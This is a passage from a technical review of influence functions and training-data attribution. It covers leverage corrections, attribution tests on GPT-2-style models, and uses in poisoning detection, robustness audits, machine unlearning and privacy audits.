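- Question word order: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"

The models follow the GPT-2 design, with 124.8 million parameters for the three smaller training sets and 355.8 million for the largest. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the correct sentence higher, first for the full model and then for the filtered one. Guessing would give 50%. The ratios of parameters to sentences assume the same average sentence length throughout.

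| Training tokens | $d/n$ by sentence | Reflexives | Polarity items | *There* quantifiers | Question order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 71 | 58.1 → 61.7 | 34.0 → 18.0 | 91.7 → 68.5 | 21.8 → 12.6 |
| 130 million | 37 | 59.6 → 56.9 | 41.0 → 26.0 | 97.1 → 87.5 | 22.0 → 19.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.7 | 74.7 → 30.5 | 73.0 → 46.0 | 98.1 → 93.4 | 39.3 → 27.8 |
| 5.6 billion | 2.4 | 75.0 → 49.9 | 86.0 → 54.0 | 98.1 → 91.3 | 58.7 → 44.5 |

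The models learned the grammar better with more data, and filtering usually lowered their accuracy to around chance or below. Quantifiers after *there* were the exception, perhaps because the filter missed some relevant sentences.

Three attribution methods then ranked the training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct test sentence than the incorrect one. GradSim ignores curvature and compares the projected gradients directly. For the largest model, the percentage of top-ten sentences with the property was:

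| Property | Test pairs | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Polarity items | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| *There* quantifiers | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Question order | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

The baseline was BM25, a standard text-search formula that scores sentences by the words they share with the query. It identified the reflexive sentences perfectly, equalled the best method on question order and did worse elsewhere. Its perfect score is less impressive because Sindlinger and colleagues had selected the reflexive sentences by searching for the same pronouns.

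Facts were harder. Each test fact links two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mention both names and many that mention only one. Accuracy fell from 18.8% to 15.1% for the largest model and from 20.5% to 17.3% for another model trained on Wikipedia. At most 35% of the top-ten sentences mentioned both names for the first model, and at most 26% for the second. TrackStar did best on facts, followed closely by K-FAC.

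A low percentage doesn't necessarily mean the scores are wrong. For reflexives, K-FAC often selected related sentences such as "The boy hurt his knee", which may well have helped the model learn the rule. The test counts these as misses because it never measures the effect of removing a single sentence.

Random variation between training runs also affects the choice of test items. The full and filtered models started from the same parameters, but each was trained only once, with the data in a different order. At 68 million tokens, the full model was right and the filtered one wrong on 276 reflexive pairs, while the opposite happened on 312. The models probably differ by chance on many of those 276 pairs, so there may be no removed sentences that explain the difference.

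### What the filtered-data test shows about dimension

K-FAC retrieved reflexives significantly better in the models with the least training data, and its results for the other three properties differed only modestly between training sets. If high dimension were the main reason for poor retrieval, the models with the least data should have done worst, because they have about thirty times as many parameters per training sentence as the models with the most.

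This is weak evidence that dimension is not the main problem, because the test items and the quality of the models also changed with the amount of data. The models saw each sentence only once, so they were less likely to fit individual sentences closely than the small networks that researchers train for many passes. Normalising the scores would also have cancelled much of the leverage error.

The top-ten measure is also insensitive to large changes in the scores. Using 16 test pairs for each grammatical property, Sindlinger and colleagues replaced the projection with another approximation that Grosse and colleagues had used. Across the sentences that contain the property, the Spearman correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.20 to 0.75. Yet the percentage of correct top-ten results stayed within 6 points of the best variant's. Raising the damping tenfold changed the average percentage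 by less than 2 points. A method could therefore make large errors in estimating the effects of individual sentences and still do about as well on this test.

### Different questions behind the scores

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly on most of the tasks they tried. They blamed errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, and the definition of influence itself, since parameters can change without a corresponding change in behaviour. None of these causes depends directly on $d/n$.

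Li, Zhao and colleagues develop the third point in a later paper, *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), where they argue that methods often give different results because they estimate different quantities. An influence score depends on which behaviour one measures, how one changes the training example and how the model then responds, so two exact scores can differ if any of these does.

They tested this with a regularised logistic regression on clothing images, for which they could compute exact answers. Changing the measured behaviour from the loss to the score of one class significantly changed the ranking of examples, as did increasing an example's weight instead of removing it. The influence function's ranking was almost unrelated to the ranking by the effect of one extra gradient step. GradSim corresponds to that single step, so it may disagree with K-FAC partly because the two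 methods estimate different quantities.

The effects of removing and upweighting an example differ partly because of leverage. In linear regression, adding a second copy of an example has the opposite sign to removing it, and the size of the effect is the influence estimate divided by $1+h_i$ instead of $1-h_i$. The two earlier examples had influence estimates of 1.0 and 0.5 and leverages of 0.1 and 0.8. Removing the second has the larger effect, but duplicating them has effects of size 0.91 and 0.28, so the two interventions rank the examples in opposite orders even though both calculations are exact. With low leverages, the two rankings would agree.

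A better Hessian wouldn't fix a poor choice of which behaviour to measure. Li and colleagues found that measuring a behaviour closer to the one of interest can reveal relevant training examples that the usual loss-based score obscures. In a grammar test by Sindlinger and colleagues, ranking training sentences by their influence on the correct test sentence alone worked much worse for reflexives and polarity items than ranking them by their influence on the contrast between the correct and incorrect sentences.

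### Following the training run

Another approach drops the assumption that training has reached a minimum. Trajectory-based methods ask what would have happened if one example had been missing from a single training step, with everything else in the run unchanged. If example $i$ appears at step $s$ of a run with $T$ steps, the standard first-order estimate of the change in test loss is

$$\eta_s\,\nabla\ell_0(\theta_T)^\top\Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_tH_t)\Big]\nabla\ell_i(\theta_s),$$

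where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, $\theta_t$ the parameters and $H_t$ the Hessian of the batch at step $t$. Dropping the example shifts the parameters at step $s$, and each later factor describes how one more step changes that shift.

This formula has no missing leverage factor. For a quadratic loss and plain gradient descent, it gives the parameter change exactly, because the later Hessians are those of the altered run. However, it measures something narrower than the effect of retraining without the example, especially if the model sees the example more than once.

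Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, looked for the errors that remain. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts each parameter's step using past gradients. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared both formulas with actual reruns. The table gives Spearman's coefficient for the two language models.

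| Model and data | Learning rate | Gradient-descent formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00005 | 0.432 | 0.825 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.000002 | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the right optimiser raised the coefficient by at least 74% in every row. A lower learning rate also raised it. For Llama, the AdamW coefficient more than doubled as the learning rate fell, although the number of parameters stayed the same. Estimates can therefore be poor or fairly good at the same $d/n$.

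In a small network trained on digits, Deng and colleagues traced most of the remaining error to the estimated change in parameters rather than to the linear approximation of the test loss. The error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in the run. They also derived a way to estimate the error without retraining, and its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the measured errors. These errors arise because the curvature changes as the parameters move, so correcting for leverage wouldn't remove them.

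### Sampling instead of inverting the Hessian

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, which Kreer, Wu and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, replaces the inverse Hessian with random sampling. The method moves the parameters around their trained values by taking gradient steps with added noise, and records the losses along the way. In the ideal case, parameters $\theta$ appear with a probability proportional to

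$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{j=1}^n\ell_j(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2\Big),$$

where $\gamma$ controls how tightly the samples stay near the trained parameters $\hat\theta$. The estimated effect of removing example $i$ on the test loss is the covariance between $\ell_i$ and $\ell_0$ across the samples. If the two losses tend to rise together, the model would probably do worse on the test example without the training example.

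Kreer and colleagues show that the leading term of this covariance is the ordinary influence estimate with damping $\gamma$. Further terms account for the losses' curvature. The method also doesn't require training to have reached a minimum or the Hessian to be invertible.

However, it does not correct for leverage. In linear regression, the covariance between a training loss and a prediction equals the damped influence estimate, so it omits the same factor of $1-h_i$.

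Kreer and colleagues trained an image network with about 2 million parameters on CIFAR-10, then retrained it on many random subsets of the images and correlated the actual losses with the losses each method predicted. The Bayesian estimates matched EK-FAC within the margin of error on larger sets of images and did slightly better on smaller ones. Both methods consistently beat TRAK and a plain comparison of gradients.

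All the methods did better when the subsets came from a smaller pool of images. A smaller pool raises $d/n$ in the retrained networks, which by itself would suggest worse results. Kreer and colleagues point out that removing a few images from a small set makes a larger relative change. That change is easier to distinguish from the random variation between runs, and this may affect the correlation more than any loss of accuracy from the higher $d/n$.

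The Bayesian estimates did less well on language models. In a fine-tuning test on Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters, they were less accurate than EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling in language models. On models with up to billions of parameters, they compared only the computation required. On the largest model, with 400 training sequences and 18 test prompts, sampling was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC.

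### How to measure leverage in a language model

No study found so far reports the leverage of training examples in a large language model. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* defines a damped version of the sum of these leverages, but the sum would not show which examples have high leverage.

The software behind K-FAC could measure an approximate version of a text's leverage. For the usual language-model loss, the Gauss–Newton curvature of a text equals the average of $gg^\top$, where $g$ is the text's gradient when the correct tokens are replaced by random draws from the model's own predictions. The average of $g^\top H^{-1}g$ over such draws is therefore the text's leverage summed over all directions. K-FAC already uses such draws to estimate curvature, and the scoring step already corrects gradients for that curvature. If $H$ is the summed Hessian, the squared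 length of a corrected gradient is $g^\top H^{-1}g$. Current methods compute a similar length for the real tokens but then remove it by normalising.

Researchers would still need to know how the total is divided among directions, since a total of 2 could mean 0.01 in each of 200 directions or almost 1 in each of two or three. They could estimate the largest share for a sample of texts and repeat the calculation with less damping to see how much it rises. Where that share is large, they could compare the influence estimate with a Newton step, which needs no retraining.

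## Consequences for debugging and auditing models

The harm from an underestimate depends on how the influence scores are used. A developer looking for mislabelled examples checks them in order of score, so mainly needs the ranking to be right. An economist testing whether dropping 1% of a survey would reverse a result needs the size of the estimated effect to be right. A company that has to delete a customer's data from a model needs a guaranteed limit on the error. A privacy auditor needs to find the few people whose records the model exposes most.

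### Mislabelled and poisoned examples

In a data poisoning attack, someone adds misleading examples to a model's training data. Rubinstein and Hopkins simulated a simple attack on their truck-or-automobile classifier, in which the attacker tries to make the model misclassify a particular test image by adding that image to the training set with the wrong label. They repeated the simulation with different images, estimated how much removing each added image would change the model's score on it, and compared the estimates with the actual change after retraining without the image. The influence function tended to underestimate the change, while the rescaled estimates were much closer.

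The experiment measured the size of the effect but not how high the poisoned image would rank in a list of suspicious examples. The underestimate matters for ranking if the poisoned image has higher leverage than the images it competes with. The convex theory's equation for an example's own score shows how inaccurate the ranking can be.

Suppose two mislabelled images are each added separately to the training data. A model trained without either image gives each false label a probability of 0.05. The images differ only in $\gamma_i$, which measures how easily an image's score can change, given the rest of the data. $\gamma_i$ is small for an image with many similar neighbours and large for an isolated one.

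| | Image with neighbours ($\gamma_i=2$) | Isolated image ($\gamma_i=20$) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the false label after training on it | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Leverage | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Change in own score, influence function | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Change in own score, rescaled | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Change in own loss, influence function | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| Change in own loss, rescaled but linearised | 1.29 | 0.92 |
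| Change in own loss, evaluated at the rescaled score | 1.43 | 2.81 |

The attack succeeds only with the isolated image, yet the influence function gives the failed attack the higher score. The model has learned the isolated image's false label, so that image's gradient is small, like that of any well-fitted example. The model's prediction still differs from the other image's label, so that image's gradient stays large.

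Rescaling corrects the order for the change in score. It doesn't correct the order for the change in loss (self-influence) unless one also evaluates the loss at the rescaled score instead of linearising it. (High leverage alone isn't a sign of a wrong label, because a rare but correctly labelled image has it too.)

Rubinstein and Hopkins don't expect rescaled influence functions to be a secure general defence against poisoning. An attacker could get around them by adding near-copies of a poisoned example. In linear regression, if ten identical examples have a leverage of 0.09 each, removing all ten changes the model 91 times as much as removing one, so each looks unimportant when scored alone. A developer can reduce this risk by grouping near-duplicates and scoring each group with a full Newton step.

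### Conclusions that depend on a few data points

Researchers also use influence functions to check published research. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, ask how much a conclusion could change if someone dropped the small share of the data that most affects it. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, calculate that testing every way to drop 16 of 16,500 data points would take over $10^{46}$ years at one second per analysis.

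Broderick and colleagues instead compute the influence of each data point on the quantity behind the conclusion, such as a regression coefficient or one end of its confidence interval. They then add up the influences, largest first, until the total is enough to reverse the conclusion.

One example from Broderick and colleagues is a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The original analysis found that access to the loans changed household profit by −4.55 dollars per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. One household had an estimated influence of 4.95, so removing it should raise the effect to 0.40. Broderick and colleagues removed it, reran the regression and got 0.4. Removing 15 households gave an effect of 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, which is statistically significant and opposite in sign to the original estimate.

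The estimate was this accurate because the regression has only two parameters. The average leverage is 2/16,500, or about 0.0001, so the household mattered because of its extreme profit, not its leverage.

Large samples don't protect against this kind of fragility. Let $\psi_i$ be the influence of data point $i$, $\Delta$ the change that would reverse the conclusion, and $\alpha$ the share of the data that one may drop. Broderick and colleagues define the noise as $\hat\sigma=\sqrt{n\sum_i\psi_i^2}$ and show that their method reports a conclusion as fragile when

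$$\frac{\Delta}{\hat\sigma}\le T_\alpha,\qquad\text{where}\quad T_\alpha\le\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

The number $T_\alpha$ depends on the shape of the distribution of influences and doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. If the influences are normally distributed, $T_\alpha$ is about 0.027 for $\alpha=0.01$. With 40,000 data points and a ratio $\Delta/\hat\sigma$ of 0.02, the estimate lies four standard errors from zero, yet dropping 1% of the data would reverse its sign.

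An underestimate can hide fragility. By the same formula, $T_\alpha$ can't exceed 0.0995 when $\alpha=0.01$, so a conclusion with a ratio of 0.12 passes the audit whatever the distribution. Suppose the regression has half as many parameters as data points, every leverage is 0.5 and the cross-leverages are negligible. The true effects are then twice the estimates, and dropping 1% of the data could change the result by up to $0.199\,\hat\sigma$, enough to reverse it. Regressions in economics can have nearly that many parameters per data point when they include a separate intercept for every village or firm.

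A single refit can confirm a finding of fragility. If the conclusion reverses when an analyst removes the selected data points and repeats the analysis, it is fragile, even if the estimate used to select them was poor. Broderick and colleagues recommend this refit, which gives an exact lower bound on the largest possible change. A finding of robustness has no comparable check, because it is a claim about every subset of the permitted size. A refit that leaves the conclusion unchanged shows only that removing that particular subset doesn't reverse it.

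*Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the audit to gene-expression data, argues that the approximation's errors are harmless in practice. It argues that the approximation is most accurate for small subsets, and that where it is inaccurate because a reversal requires dropping many cells, the reversal wouldn't be a concern anyway. This is reasonable for the error that grows with the size of the subset, but it doesn't cover the error from leverage, which can make the estimate wrong even for a single data point.

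Without assuming an adversary, Huang and colleagues tested whether published approximations could detect when dropping less than 1% of the data would overturn a conclusion from ordinary linear regression. Many of the approximations missed such fragile conclusions, even in regressions with one explanatory variable and an intercept. The researchers built test cases around specific causes of failure, including one data point with very high leverage and a small residual, and a small clump of points far from the rest.

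A made-up regression through the origin shows why debugging and auditing are both difficult. A thousand points have $x$-values of 0.1 or −0.1 and lie exactly on a line with a slope of −1. One more point, at $x=30$, $y=30$, has a leverage of 0.989 and pulls the fitted slope up to 0.978. The influence function predicts that removing this point would lower the slope to 0.956, so the audit would report a robust positive slope, but the slope without the point is actually −1. The influence function ranks this point first here, so an analyst who refitted without it would discover the reversal. Refitting is therefore worthwhile even when the estimate suggests that the conclusion is safe.

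Rescaling gives the exact answer for one outlier but fails if there are two. Two identical points at $x=30$ each have a leverage of about 0.5, and the rescaled estimates predict that removing both would lower the slope by 0.022, but it actually falls by 1.989. Removing the points one at a time and recalculating after each removal solves the problem. The slope falls by 0.011 after the first removal and by 1.978 after the second.

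This stepwise method, which removes the data point with the largest exact effect and refits before choosing the next, was the only one that passed all of Huang and colleagues' tests. It was also orders of magnitude faster than some competitors. Removing 1% of 16,500 data points takes 165 refits. The method could still fail if a clump is so large that removing any one member has almost no effect, because it would then start somewhere else. Methods that search more systematically for the smallest decisive subset exist for linear regression, but the number of optimisation problems one of them must solve grows like $d^{d/2}$, or about 100,000 for ten parameters. Huang and colleagues found failures among these methods too.

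### Machine unlearning

In machine unlearning, the added noise has to hide the distance between the updated parameters and those of a retrained model. Since the developer hasn't retrained, the only available measure of that distance is a theoretical bound $E$. With Gaussian noise, the standard formula from differential privacy sets the standard deviation for each parameter to

$$\sigma=\frac{E}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)},$$

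where smaller values of $\varepsilon$ (below 1) and $\delta$ make the two models harder to tell apart. For $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0.00001$, the noise is about ten times the bound.

Loose bounds therefore lead to more noise than necessary. In the earlier logistic regression with ten parameters, the older bound of about 100 would require noise of about 1,000 in each parameter, which would make the model useless because the whole parameter vector has a length of only about 1. The tight rate of order $10^{-7}$ from Rubinstein and Hopkins corresponds to noise of about $10^{-6}$, which would leave the model practically unchanged. The update and its actual error are the same in both cases.

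A loose bound also limits how many deletions a developer can process before retraining. If the bound grows with the square of the number of deleted examples and is 10,000 times too large, the developer has to retrain after a hundredth as many deletions as a tight bound would allow.

A tighter mathematical analysis can't help if the update itself is inaccurate. Suppose a model has 1,000 parameters and a parameter vector of length 1, and deleting an example should move it by 0.1. If the influence function captures half of this change, the error is 0.05, and the noise needed to hide it has a total length of about 15, far longer than the parameter vector itself. If a Newton step reduced the error to 0.001, the noise would have a length of about 0.3. When influence functions are used to delete examples, a larger underestimate therefore requires more noise, which preserves less of the original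 model.

Developers cannot yet use the new rates as a certificate, because the rates leave out constants and assume Gaussian features. People also choose whether to request deletion, so the guarantee has to hold for the worst choice of examples, not just random ones. The more general theorem by Rubinstein and Hopkins uses conditions that a developer could try to verify near the Newton step. But the amount of noise would then depend on the dataset and could reveal something about the deleted data, unless the developer accounts for this separately.

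### Privacy audits of single examples

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data, usually from how well the model fits it. Records with higher leverage are easier to detect. In linear regression, training on an example multiplies its loss by $(1-h_i)^2$, where $h_i$ is its leverage. At a leverage of 0.01, the loss is 2% lower than it would have been without the example, which an attacker can hardly notice. At 0.5, it is 75% lower.

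Dorseuil and colleagues calculate how much an example's loss would rise, on average, if it were missing from an unpenalised linear regression with Gaussian features. When $n-d$ is large, the rise is about

$$\frac{2\,\varepsilon_i^2\,D_i}{n-d},$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the example's deviation from the true linear rule and $D_i$ is again its squared distance from the centre of the features. The most exposed examples are both unusual and hard to predict.

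Researchers normally audit single examples by simulating the attack. The strongest attack in these experiments, LiRA, requires training many "shadow" models on random halves of the data and comparing each example's loss in models trained with and without it. Dorseuil and colleagues trained 200 shadow models per dataset, then tested whether influence scores from one model could identify the same vulnerable examples. They scored each example by its estimated effect on its own loss, computed for the last layer only, and selected the 5% with the highest scores. The table shows what percentage of the most vulnerable 1% of examples were in this selection, averaged over 16 models. A random selection would contain 5% of them.

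| Data and model | Training loss | Influence function | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 53.7 | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 23.5 | 35.2 | 36.8 |
| Blood cell images, linear layer on frozen features | 74.3 | 87.1 | 90.4 |
| California house prices, network | 52.2 | 75.5 | 74.9 |
| Film review sentences, linear layer on frozen features | 10.7 | 8.9 | 8.2 |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 18.6 | 18.3 |

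The influence function found almost as many vulnerable examples as the Newton step, and the differences are small compared with the variation between models. The leverage correction thus mattered little for this ranking, even though in theory the two estimates differ greatly in size at high leverage. Both estimates multiply an example's error by its leverage, so both rank unusual examples higher. The Newton step's additional factor of $1/(1-h_i)$ changes the order only if the leverages are high and uneven.

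Both did worse than the plain training loss on ImageNet-100, where some of the models fitted up to 99% of their training images correctly. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest that near interpolation the remaining loss no longer shows which images were hard to learn. Leverage also added little to the loss on this dataset, since the two had a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 on CIFAR-100. Dorseuil and colleagues had to approximate the Hessian on ImageNet-100, which may have contributed to the poor results.

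Computing influence for the whole network instead of the last layer did not improve the results. On CIFAR-10, the 1% of images with the highest full-network scores included 15% of the most vulnerable 1%, compared with 24% for the last layer and 17% for the loss. The full-network calculation took over two hours per model instead of 30 seconds. It also needed a very large damping constant of 10, which lowers the computed leverage and may partly explain the poor result.

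The last-layer scores are 1,000 to 10,000 times faster to compute than the shadow models are to train, so they are a sensible way to choose which examples to study first. But a low score doesn't show that an example is safe. On CIFAR-10, an auditor who examined only the highest-scoring 5% would miss more than a third of the most vulnerable images. Deleting the exposed examples isn't a solution because it often exposes new ones, as Dorseuil and colleagues point out.

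### A check for classifiers on frozen features

A developer who fits a logistic regression to frozen features can measure the influence function's error directly. The following procedure uses invented figures for a classifier trained on 10,000 images with 2,000 features each.

1. **Train to the minimum and compute every leverage.** Suppose that the average leverage is 0.12. It can't exceed $d/n=0.2$, so a higher value would point to a mistake in the calculation. The gap between 0.12 and 0.2 comes from the penalty.
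2. **Look at the spread.** Suppose that the median is 0.08, the 99th percentile is 0.60 and the maximum is 0.85. The correction factors are then 1.09, 2.5 and 6.7. An example at the 99th percentile could have more than twice the effect of a median example with the same influence score, so the ranking is doubtful even though the average leverage is low.
3. **Vary the penalty.** Retrain with a penalty ten times as strong and one a tenth as strong. If the average leverage changes to 0.04 and 0.18, the penalty has a strong effect on how high-dimensional the model is. The scores from the stronger penalty may be more accurate, but they describe a different model and can't replace the scores for the one in use.
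4. **Rescale.** Divide each influence estimate by one minus the leverage and compare the two lists. Examples that rise sharply deserve a look, since they are the ones that the influence function could have hidden.
5. **Remove sets of examples and refit.** Use perhaps 20 sets with high scores on either list and 20 random sets, all of the same size. Add some clusters of similar examples, because the correction ignores the curvature that they share.
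6. **Compare the estimates with the refits.** Report both the rank correlation and the slope of a line through the origin, with the estimate on the horizontal axis. A slope above 1 means that the estimates are too small.

Six sets are too few for a real check but enough to show the calculation. The numbers are changes in one test example's score.

| Set | Influence function | Rescaled | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
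| High score, A | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| High score, B | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| High score, C | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.70 |
| Random, D | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Random, E | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Random, F | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

For the influence function, the slope is 1.41 and Spearman's coefficient is 0.83. The coefficient is this high mostly because any reasonable method can tell the high-scoring sets from the random ones. Among the three high-scoring sets alone, it is −0.5, and the influence function ranks the set with the largest effect last. The rescaled estimates have a slope of 1.03 and rank all the sets correctly. Reporting results separately for each way of choosing sets is therefore important, especially since the influence function's ranking failed on Cat vs Dog when Rubinstein and Hopkins combined several of these ways.

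If the slope is well above 1 but the order is right within each group of sets, the influence function is good enough for finding examples to inspect, but not for a robustness audit. If the estimates are still wrong after rescaling, the developer can compute a full Newton step for the same sets. If the Newton step agrees with the refits, the removed examples share curvature, probably because they are near-duplicates. If it doesn't, either training stopped too early or the curvature changes too much during the removal for one step to be accurate, and only refitting is reliable.

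### Which steps carry over to deep networks

The comparison with retraining still works if the network is small enough to retrain, but it takes more compute because the developer has to repeat each removal with several random seeds and include runs without any removal. Reporting the slope is just as useful.

The leverage calculation carries over only to the last layer. The privacy experiments show that the last-layer calculation can still be useful, although it misses examples that mainly changed the features. Leverages for the whole network depend on the damping constant. Comparing their average with $d/n$ is not very informative, because $d/n$ is often far above 1, while a leverage never exceeds 1.

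Dividing by one minus the leverage isn't a valid correction for a whole network, because an example can add curvature in many directions. The effect of varying the penalty is also harder to interpret in a network, because it changes the features as well as the leverages, and possibly the minimum that training reaches. An improvement in accuracy therefore wouldn't show that leverage had been the problem.

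Developers can't do the refits for a large language model, and the tests on filtered training data don't give a slope. A developer who needs the size of an effect could run the full check on a small fine-tuned model, where retraining is feasible, but the measured slope would apply to that model and its fine-tuning data, not to the original training run.
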